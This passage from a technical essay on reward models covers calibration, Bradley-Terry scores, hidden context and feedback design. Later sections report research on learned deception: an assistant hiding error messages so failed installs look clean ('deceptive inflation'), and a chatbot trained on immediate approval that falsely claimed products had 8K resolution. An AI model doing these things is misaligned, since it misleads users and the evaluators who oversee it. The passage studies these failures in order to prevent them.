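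Across four benchmarks, with 16 rollouts per reference, BayesianPRM reduced the average Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173 and the positive Brier score, which counts only overestimates, from 0.195 to 0.148. The difference between the two scores is the error from underestimates, which rose from about 0.014 to 0.025. When another model finished the solutions, this error rose from 0.027 to 0.056. BayesianPRM is more accurate overall, but part of the improvement comes from deliberately lowering the ratings. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment can only lower ratings and that its strength has to be set by hand. It could make the ratings worse for a model stronger than the one that produced the labels.

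In a separate comparison, BayesianPRM had a Brier score of 0.123, against 0.167 for the paper's version of quantile regression. BayesianPRM had done much worse in the main test, scoring 0.173. The main difference in set-up was that a fifth of the training data in the separate comparison had labels from the model that would finish the solutions. This suggests that getting labels from that model matters at least as much as the choice of method.

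### When calibration matters

A verifier that only has to pick the best of several finished answers doesn't need calibrated ratings, because any increasing distortion, such as 1 − (1 − p)⁸, leaves their order unchanged. The Qwen verifier was badly calibrated for Llama-3.2-1B, but when it picked from 64 answers to each MATH500 problem, accuracy rose from 23% to 48%. ReasonEval was better calibrated to begin with but worse at picking. Its choice among 64 answers from Qwen-2.5-7B was right 75% of the time, less often than a single answer from that model.

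Deciding how many answers to sample does require a probability. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one correct answer is

n = log(1 − C)/log(1 − p), rounded up.

To have a 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer, a system needs 5 attempts if its success rate is 0.5 and 14 if it is 0.2. If a verifier rates a question at 0.5 when the true rate is 0.2, the system makes 5 attempts and finds a correct answer only 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. It must also recognise which of its answers is correct.

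Hard labels cause an even larger error. If a rating equals 1 − (1 − p)⁸, then log(1 − rating) is eight times log(1 − p), so the formula gives an eighth of the attempts needed, before rounding. For a true success rate of 0.2, it gives 2 attempts instead of 14, and the chance that at least one of the 2 succeeds is 36%.

Park and colleagues tested such budgets with C set to 0.99 and a maximum of 64 attempts, using the verifier's rating of the bare question. With the Qwen verifier's original ratings, the formula gave an average of 1.04 attempts per MATH500 problem. It gives a single attempt only when the rating is at least 0.99, so the verifier must have rated nearly every question that highly. Such ratings are reasonable as judgements of correctness, since a bare question contains no wrong steps, but not as forecasts of success. Llama-3.2-1B stayed at 23% accuracy. With corrected ratings, it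 made about 41 attempts per problem and reached 46%, close to its 48% with 64 attempts. Qwen-2.5-7B needed only 15 attempts to reach 84%, compared with 85% for 64. On AIME, the corrected ratings led to at least 91% of the maximum number of attempts, so they saved little.

For these budgets, Park and colleagues used the 10th percentile instead of an average. Suppose a rating of 0.2 covers equal numbers of questions with success rates of 0.05 and 0.35. The rating is perfectly calibrated, but 14 attempts find a correct answer only 75% of the time, because they fail on nearly half of the harder questions. A low estimate protects against this but uses extra attempts on easy questions. The expected chance of success may therefore not be the best number for setting a budget, even when a verifier could supply it.

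### Correct answers and desirable outcomes

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of a correct answer measures expected desirability only if all correct answers are equally good and all wrong ones equally bad. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found that a substantial share contained wrong steps, with a larger share for harder problems. Such a solution is worse for a student who copies the method, though it may not be for someone who needs only the final number. Verifiers often miss these errors. On a set of 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the two verifiers the team released found the error in 54% and 58% of cases on average, and no other verifier they tested exceeded 38%.

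Wrong answers can differ even more in value. Suppose an engineer asks for the load a beam can carry. A correct answer is worth 10 to her, and a wrong one is worth 0 if she notices the error and −1,000 if she builds on it. One solution has a 0.95 chance of being correct, but she wouldn't notice if it were wrong. Another has a 0.9 chance, and any error in it would be obvious. Their expected utilities are 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 and 0.9 × 10 = 9. She should use the second solution, but a verifier with perfect success probabilities would score the first higher.

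## What scores learned from comparisons measure

A verifier can learn from final answers that a program checks, but a reward model for letters of apology can usually learn only from raters' choices between letters. A choice shows which letter a rater prefers but not by how much, so the sizes of the gaps between scores come from an assumption about how people choose.

### From choices to scores

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength and makes its chance of beating another answer equal to its share of their combined strength. An answer of strength 3 thus beats one of strength 1 three times in four. The score r is the logarithm of the strength, so

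P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))]

The two drafts from the first section scored 2.3 and 0.8, a difference of 1.5, so the model predicts that 82% of raters will choose the first.

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the loss by taking the logarithm of that probability, which turns a product over all the comparisons into a sum, and reversing its sign. Each comparison then contributes

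loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log[1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))]

With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if a rater chooses the first draft and 1.70 if she chooses the second.

Now let many raters compare the same two answers, and let q be the share who prefer A. If P is the predicted share, the slope of the average loss with respect to the gap is P − q. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted share equals the actual one, which happens when

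r(A) − r(B) = log[q/(1 − q)]

The right-hand side is the log-odds that a rater prefers A. A gap of 1.1 means three quarters of raters prefer A, and a gap of 0 means they split evenly.

If all the raters agree, widening the gap between two scores always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. The gap's size then depends on when the developers stop training and whether they penalise large scores. Near unanimity, a small change in agreement also changes the gap a lot. The gap grows from 4.6 to 6.9 when agreement rises from 99% to 99.9%, a difference that would take thousands of raters to measure well.

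Developers rarely have even two judgements of the same pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with a public contest between 130 chatbots, in which the average chatbot took part in more than 26,000 comparisons. An answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison. The network has to estimate agreement from other pairs that look similar, so q is a share across both raters and similar pairs.

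### Levels and gaps across prompts

Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, and the loss depends only on the difference between those answers' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every possible answer to one prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged. If two answers about train times score 7.1 and 6.0, we can't conclude that either is better than an apology that scored 2.3 on another prompt. A network will produce some overall level of scores for each prompt, but the comparisons don't determine that level, so they give no basis for a rule such as "send any answer scoring below 1 to a human".

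Comparisons between answers to different prompts would determine how score levels for those prompts compare. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons, and argue that raters would make fewer mistakes because the answers tend to differ more in quality. Raters would need to know what to compare, though, since a poor answer to an urgent question may matter more than a good answer to a trivial one.

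A developer can compare two chatbots on the same prompts without knowing the constant for each prompt, because both chatbots' scores include the same constants. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that two sets of scores represent the same preferences between chatbots exactly when they differ only by a constant for each prompt and one positive factor common to all prompts. The common factor is the harder requirement to meet, because a gap of 2 in score has to matter equally on every prompt.

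Even when raters agree on which answer is better, the difference between the learned scores may not reflect how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. The learned scores differ by about the same amount in both cases.

The score gap between two answers can even be larger when the difference between them matters less. If 99% of raters prefer an answer without a typo to one with it, the gap is 4.6. If only 60% prefer an answer that avoids a grave medical error, because the other 40% miss the error and like the tone of the answer containing it, the gap is 0.4. A chatbot trained to raise its average score would therefore gain more from removing one typo than from avoiding eleven such errors.

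### When a gap does measure a difference in utility

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that how often people choose one option over another reveals how strongly they prefer it. He assumed that people judge each option with a random error and choose whichever seems better at that moment. The errors reverse the choice more often when the options are close in value, so the frequency of reversals measures the distance between them.

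Thurstone's errors follow a normal distribution. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry formula results if they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because the difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution. If s is the scale of the noise and u is utility,

r(A) − r(B) = [u(A) − u(B)] / s

If s is the same for every pair, the gaps between scores are proportional to differences in utility. Sun and colleagues also prove that, under these assumptions and some technical ones, the gaps between a network's scores approach the true gaps as the number of comparisons grows.

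If s varies, the same difference in utility can produce very different gaps. A difference of 2 gives a gap of 4 when s is 0.5, so 98% of raters agree. When s is 4, the gap is 0.5 and 62% agree. Suppose the typo lowers utility by 1 and the medical error lowers it by 1,000. Gaps of 4.6 and 0.4 would then require the noise s to be about 11,000 times as large for the medical answers as for the spelling.

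The inferred differences in score also depend on the assumed distribution of the noise. With the same shares of 99% and 60%, the first difference is 11.3 times the second under the Bradley-Terry model, but 9.2 times under Thurstone's model, which assumes normal errors. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay for the better answer, and found that the amounts bunched more tightly than a logistic distribution would. This is weak evidence about the noise, because their distribution mixes many thousands of pairs, while the Bradley-Terry assumption concerns repeated judgements of one pair.

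The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 without a theory of errors, by assuming that adding options never changes the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B. In 1958 the economist Gerard Debreu had shown that we don't need to know the exact noise curve to measure utility. Roughly, his main condition is that if A beats B as often as C beats D, then A beats C as often as B beats D. If the options are also plentiful enough, we can assign utilities so that the option with higher utility wins more often when the difference is larger. Only the zero point and unit of these utilities are arbitrary.

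Debreu's result measures utility differences by how often a person chooses one option over another. It doesn't show that the same person would weigh gambles by those differences, which expected utility requires.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

So far, raters have disagreed only because of error around one shared utility. They also disagree because they want different things or follow different instructions. Hidden context is anything that influences their judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out how hidden context affects the scores learned with the Bradley-Terry loss.

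They describe a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. One question is whether an answer should mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. In their example 80% of the customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else. As an illustration, let the mention cost each of them 1 unit of utility and give each of the others 20. The expected gain is

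0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

But only 20% of raters choose the answer that mentions the grant, so its score is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.4 relative to the other answer. Training a model to maximize this score makes it leave out the grant, so the students who need that information don't get it.

If the grant were worth 2 to the low-income students instead of 20, the expected gain would be −0.4, but everyone would still make the same choices, so no one could distinguish the two situations by analyzing those choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this point as a theorem. They compare an option worth 0 to everyone with an alternative in two cases. In the first, the alternative is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, but the alternative's expected utility is 1 in the first and −1 in the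 second. So no method that uses comparisons alone can always rank options by expected utility, even with unlimited data.

Scores learned with the Bradley-Terry loss rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating an answer drawn at random from the alternatives, with a tie counting as half a win. This theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear, and a network flexible enough to give each answer any score.

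The proof rests on what happens at the minimum of the loss. There, without a penalty on large scores, each answer's predicted wins against all the others add up to its actual wins. Since predicted wins rise with the score, an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. In a case from their proofs, raters compare three answers:

| Answer | Utility | Expected utility | Borda count | Fitted score |
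|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

A beats each of its rivals 60% of the time, so the majority always favours the answer with the higher expected utility. B still gets the top score because it beats C 90% of the time. Without C in the data, A would come first. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included.

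The Borda count can also be described as the share of alternatives that an answer beats for each rater, averaged over raters. It can differ from expected utility because it ignores how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. A low-income student who puts the grant answer first contributes the same amount whether it is worth 2 or 20 to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone, and an option from 0.8 up is worth twice its number to half the raters and nothing to the rest. Options 0.7 and 0.9 therefore have expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.9, but Borda counts of 0.8 and 0.5. The learned scores closely followed the Borda counts.

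Ignoring large stakes is sometimes defensible. As Siththaranjan and colleagues note, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and adding up different people's utilities raises the problem of how to compare them. The Borda count also rewards dishonest ratings, which is harder to defend. A rater can help her favourite answer by ranking its strongest rival below answers she actually likes less.

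An answer's residual is its utility in a particular context minus its average utility. If the residuals are independent and identically distributed across answers, and differences between them can be arbitrarily small, then the learned order matches the order of expected utility. Residuals that come from slips of attention might meet these conditions. Those that come from the students' incomes are not identically distributed, because the residuals for the grant answer are −4.2 and 16.8, while those for an alternative worth 0 to everyone are always 0.

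This condition guarantees only the order of the scores. For the gaps between scores to be proportional to differences in expected utility, the residuals must also have the form that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Recording context, such as each student's income, would help because the reward model could learn that one group wants the grant information and the other doesn't. The chatbot could then mention the grant to those who want it, and nobody would have to weigh 20 against 1, even though the magnitudes would still be missing.

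### Learning a distribution instead of a score

When nobody has recorded the context, a network may still detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model outputs a range of possible utilities for each answer. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that

P(A beats B) = Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)]

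where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0. With standard deviations of 0.5 for both, A should win 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 2, it should win only 69%. The network can thus explain an answer that often loses to weak rivals and often beats strong ones by giving it a wide spread. The other version, called categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utilities.

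The spread represents disagreement in the data, which remains no matter how much data the developers collect, rather than the reward model's uncertainty about what it hasn't yet learned.

The main experiment used comparisons from Anthropic, half labelled by which answer was more helpful and half by which was more harmless. The reward models didn't receive information about which criterion was used for each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. For each prompt, the models scored a safe answer and a harmful one. Each distributional model also had a risk-averse variant, which ranked answers by the 1st percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean.

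| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scores higher | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

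The risk-averse categorical model scored the harmful answer higher about half as often as the standard model did, but lost two percentage points in helpfulness. The improvement came from risk aversion, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when answers were ranked by mean score.

For example, suppose the harmful answer has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because it is helpful but not harmless, while the safe answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their 1st percentiles are −2.0 and −0.2, so the safe answer scores higher despite its lower mean. Such a score estimates a near-worst case rather than the expected utility, though a developer may well want it.

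Distributional models also provided a measure of how much the missing criterion mattered. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in utility with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone and 53% with both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues made the hidden context stronger than it was in the original data. Most of the original harmlessness comparisons involved prompts meant to elicit harm, so reward models could infer the criterion from the prompt. To remove that clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They scored fixed pairs of answers and did not train a chatbot against these reward models. Their method is also still subject to their own theorem, because it learns only from comparisons. The means and spreads it estimates depend on the assumed shape of the distributions, and the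 researchers do not establish when those estimates are accurate.

### When a ranking is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs meaningful gaps between scores, since a correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several finished answers, as it was for verifiers. They therefore set a weaker goal, order consistency, which means ranking answers correctly as often as possible. For this, they can use an ordinary classifier that learns to predict whether an answer was chosen or rejected. Its output before conversion to a probability serves as the score.

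This is a good reply for best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Sun and colleagues used that procedure to evaluate their reward models. But their argument assumes one true reward and raters who are more often right than wrong about which answer has more of it. In the grant example, if the true reward is the students' expected utility, 80% of raters are wrong, so even the ranking is wrong.

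Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β). With β equal to 1 and two answers that were equally likely at first, a gap of 1.5 makes the higher-scoring answer 4.5 times as likely as the other. Doubling every score preserves the ranking but makes that answer 20 times as likely as the other. The gaps can also decide which choice is better when two answers lead to uncertain results, or when a chatbot must get worse on one prompt to improve on another.

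Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons cannot show how to make the second kind of trade-off, even when all the preferences belong to one developer. One chatbot may be better on a first prompt and another on a second. Two developers may agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They then give identical comparisons but want different chatbots, so no method that uses only comparisons can satisfy both. In the paper's illustration, one chatbot corrects a medical error worth 100, while the other makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. The second chatbot wins on two of the three prompts even though it adds less value overall.

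Such trade-offs do occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples while they trained a chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits it to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss. The theorem assumes noiseless choices. If every choice had noise of one known form and size, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, repeated comparisons could reveal the magnitudes. The case against comparisons would then depend on how badly the Bradley-Terry assumption fails.

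### Ratings and graded preferences

Developers can also ask each rater to report an answer's utility as a number. A network that minimises squared error on these reports learns their average for each answer. With the students' reports of −1 and +20, the grant answer would score 3.2.

Rating scales used in practice have only a few points. On a scale from 1 to 5, a high-income student might rate the answer with the grant 3 and the answer without it 4, while a low-income student rates the answer with the grant 5 and the answer without it 1. With 80% of students high-income and 20% low-income, the average difference is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, because the scale allows no difference larger than 4. The steps between points may also be unequal, and two raters may mean different things by a 4.

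In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), raters scored each of two answers and then stated a preference, from "slightly better" to "much better". After the team combined the raters' judgements, the strength of preference correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The two measures seem to capture much the same thing, though raters who have just scored two answers will naturally state a matching preference. Comparisons also picked up finer distinctions, as raters still consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time when both had the same helpfulness rating.

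The team then trained reward models on both kinds of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the better answer should score higher. A model trained on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%, and a standard Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons reached 91.5%. Weighting each comparison's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, raised the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy to 92.7%, and also starting its training from the ratings model raised it to 93.7%. These differences are small, and the benchmark only tests which of two answers scores higher, so it can't show whether training on ratings makes the gaps between scores more meaningful.

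Weighting by strength changes how a reward model settles disagreements. If the high-income students call the answer without the grant "slightly better" (weight 1) and the low-income students call the other "much better" (weight 3), the gap shrinks from −1.4 to log(0.6/0.8) = −0.3. But Wang and colleagues first reduced each pair's judgements to one by averaging the three most similar. They then discarded pairs where even those three differed widely or averaged out to no preference. With four high-income raters and one low-income rater, this procedure would drop the low-income rater's judgement as an outlier. The procedure raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, partly by removing the disagreements that hidden context produces.

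Weights of 1, 2 and 3 are also the designers' guess at how much more "much better" means than "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns this from the data using ordered logit, which adds logistic noise to the gap between two scores and compares the result with a series of thresholds. Suppose "slightly better" covers the range from 0.5 to 2, "better" from 2 to 4, and "much better" anything higher. If the gap is 3, the rater says "better" with probability 0.46 and "much better" with probability 0.27. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the scores.

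On 448 new pairs, the method predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained in older ways, and the best of these came within one grade 49% of the time. So the size of the gap between the method's scores for two answers carries information about how strongly raters will say they prefer one. On RewardBench, the method had the highest average in three of six combinations of base model and training data, and older methods had the highest in the other three.

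Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranked two answers wrongly, the average gap between the answers' scores was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for a standard Bradley-Terry model. These gaps are hard to compare because the two models may use different units. Dividing all of a model's scores by eight would make its gaps eight times smaller, but it would still rank the same answers wrongly. In ordered logit, the unit also depends on a penalty added to the loss. Without one, if some set of scores and thresholds places every training example in the right range, scaling them all up always lowers the loss.

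The method assumes that one set of thresholds fits all raters and topics. If Ann says "much better" for a gap of 1 and Ben only for a gap of 4, the shared thresholds will give the wrong gap for both. And since "much better" is the highest grade, a rater who has used it when the worse answer had a clumsy sentence has no stronger grade to use when the worse answer recommends a fatal dose.

### Willingness to pay

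Money has no highest grade, and $5 is five times $1. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected judgements from five raters on more than 25,000 pairs, which the raters said took 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. Their method fits the gaps to the stated amounts w by minimising

[r(better) − r(worse) − w]²

They prove that if each amount equals the true difference in utility and the data cover all prompts and answers, choosing a chatbot by the resulting scores always gives the one that the developer prefers.

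In a small test, raters judged three prompts one at a time and also said which of two chatbots they preferred overall. A version of DPO fitted to the amounts favoured the rater's preferred chatbot in 90% of 401 cases, while ordinary DPO did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained full chatbots with and without the amounts. On new pairs, the model trained with amounts favoured the better answer 51.6% of the time, and the model trained without them 51.1%. When each pair was weighted by the amount raters would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On purely stylistic differences, the model trained with amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. Overall, it chose the better answer only slightly more often, but its mistakes shifted towards pairs for which raters would pay less, as they should with cardinal data if the amounts measure importance.

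Another of their results is less convincing. The gaps learned from amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than the gaps learned from comparisons. A model trained to predict dollar amounts should predict them better than one trained only on comparisons, however good the Bradley-Terry model is.

Treating the amounts as utilities assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person. Adding them across people also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which would be a serious mistake in the grant example. High-income students might each pay $10 to avoid the information, because $10 means little to them, while low-income students could pay only $20 to see it. The average amount is then 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 20 = −$4, although the expected utility is still 3.2. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This would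 help if the high-income students also bid high for everything else, but it would also shrink the amounts of someone who cares more about every answer.

Whitfill and Slocum's raters also never paid the sums they named, which may be larger than what they would actually pay. Even accurate sums, if they come only from choices between guaranteed answers, don't show how much risk a person would accept to get a better answer. For future work, Whitfill and Slocum suggest inferring magnitudes from choices between lotteries, which can determine a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

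## Whether evaluators judge outcomes or expectations of them

A rater who says that the better of two answers is worth $5 to her usually hasn't used either one yet. If the answers are letters of apology to a friend, she can read both but doesn't know whether the friend will forgive her, so her choice depends on what she expects each letter to achieve. A score learned from such choices measures outcomes only as well as raters can predict them, and a system can raise its score by making raters expect a better outcome without producing one.

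### Judging from a partial record

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who compares records of an AI system's work but sees only part of what happened. For each record o, she considers the courses of events s that could have produced it, and averages their returns G(s) using her own probabilities B(s | o):

score(o) = Σ B(s | o)·G(s)

The evaluator then chooses between records by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages in place of the true returns. If the same events always produce the same record, a reward model trained on enough of her choices learns the averages, up to a constant. Its score is therefore an expected desirability based on the evaluator's own probabilities. Here the evaluator herself lacks information, whereas with hidden context the reward model lacked information that influenced the evaluator.

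In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant first installs a driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install a second program, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. If it switches off error messages before trying, a failure leaves no trace in the log and subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the user dislikes hidden errors. A log that mentions only the driver could therefore mean the assistant stopped, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5.

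Suppose the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks the two explanations of a silent log are equally likely. She rates such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. In a second case, the installation works one time in ten, and she is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, so she rates it at −4.4. The assistant's three policies then have these averages:

| | Works half the time: true | As judged | Works one time in ten: true | As judged |
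|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the assistant learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant scores higher than the truly best policy and the evaluator overestimates its results by more than she would that policy's. She overrates each hidden failure by 3, and half the attempts fail, so her average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.

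In the second case, stopping is best, but it looks suspicious. The assistant instead makes an attempt that will probably fail, with error messages on, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimates but achieves less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

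Lang and colleagues compare a policy that gets the best learned score but isn't truly best with a truly best policy that doesn't get the best score. They prove that the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The proof again assumes that the same events always produce the same record.

Making the evaluator more suspicious helps in the first case, where the assistant stops hiding errors once she is more than 5/6 sure that a silent log means a hidden error. It can't help in the second case, because if the assistant makes an attempt with errors hidden, a failure produces the same silent log as stopping and a success is visible, so the attempt always scores higher than stopping.

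Training can also make an evaluator's beliefs wrong. Suppose half of all silent logs did hide failures when she gave her judgements in the first case. Once the assistant has learned to attempt every installation with errors hidden, all silent logs hide failures, and the correct rating falls from −2 to −5. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the assistant's policy would not misjudge its average return. Real evaluators would at least need to know what the policy has started doing and give new judgements as it changes.

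### What remains ambiguous when the evaluator's beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues prove that a developer sometimes can't infer the true returns from the evaluator's choices, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of her beliefs. Her choices depend only on the average return she expects given each record, so different returns that produce the same averages lead to the same choices.

In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are shown or hidden. If the evaluator thinks the two settings are equally likely, a learner can infer from her choices only that success is worth 11 on average across them. Success is actually worth 11 in both settings, but her choices would be the same if it were worth 1 with errors shown and 21 with errors hidden. A learner that settled on the values 1 and 21 would hide errors, because with an even chance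 of success it would expect (21 − 5)/2 = 8 from hiding them and (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 from showing them.

Lang and colleagues tested a correction in four small settings, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four, and the corrected method found the best policy in three. It failed in the first case above, where the policy it chose still hid errors. The second case had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the method's success there to luck. The other two settings had no ambiguity, because a return must be a sum of rewards for individual states, and only one such sum fitted the evaluator's choices. Without ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

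These experiments are a proof of concept, since nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs this precisely. A real log may have thousands of lines, and people don't assign probabilities to everything that could have produced it. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features that matter to them. They also suggest combining many low-effort judgements of partial records with a few high-effort judgements of complete ones. The second suggestion seems more promising, because a complete record would remove the ambiguity by showing whether error messages were on.

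### Feedback after the consequences

Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world. A chatbot can influence her more directly by telling her that things will go well. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish two estimates of how well a conversation will turn out for a user. The foresight value uses the user's beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot has shaped. The hindsight value uses predictions that don't depend on the chatbot's claims.

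Their method shows evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. In the main experiment, chatbots advised simulated shoppers who each needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot could see a table describing three products, and the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, simulated the consequences and compared pairs of conversations. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training.

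Liang and colleagues measured the shopper's true utility by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,600 when a suitable television cost $1,000 scores 0.625. These are the results for a seven-billion-parameter chatbot trained with PPO, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

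| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the shoppers bought something without the feature they needed. Yet their satisfaction was almost perfect. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two of the products had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

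Liang and colleagues then tested two DPO-trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the conversation before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. With the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5. With the one trained on hindsight, it barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. Average true utility was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. For the first chatbot, initial ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

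This is good evidence that immediate approval may not match results, and that a chatbot can learn to exploit the mismatch. It is weaker evidence that simulated consequences can replace real ones. Participants shopped for products that met requirements set by the researchers, and the only consequence they learned about was whether a product had one feature. A simulator could look this up in the product table, but it couldn't look up whether a letter of apology will save a friendship.

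Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator does limited harm, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. That removes the reward for misleading the evaluator about consequences, but not the reward for giving advice that the simulator overrates. If the simulator predicts that a useless supplement will cure colds, a chatbot trained with it will learn to recommend the supplement.

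The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the effect of stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps shown. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the steps left out can be worth up to 3.1 of a possible total of 10 when the simulation shows ten further steps, and less than 0.05 when it shows fifty. With less discounting, the evaluator would have to see many more steps.

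Even if evaluators saw real outcomes, their comparisons could still favor the option with lower expected utility. Suppose one piece of financial advice has a 90% chance of gaining the user 10 units of utility and a 10% chance of losing her 1,000, while another has no effect. An evaluator who sees how each turned out prefers the risky advice 90% of the time. If the reward model sees only the advice, luck acts as hidden context, and the risky advice scores log 9 ≈ 2.2 higher, although its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. An evaluator who knew the risks and judged in advance would have chosen the advice with no effect. Averaging numerical ratings would avoid this mistake if the ratings reflected the size of the loss.

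### Reward so far, expected return or regret

Evaluators who see everything may still differ in what they are judging. Suppose two robots are each heading for a charging point, and every step costs 1. Robot A starts 10 steps away and takes two steps towards it. Robot B starts 2 steps away and takes two steps in the wrong direction. Someone who watches both clips could compare them in at least three ways:

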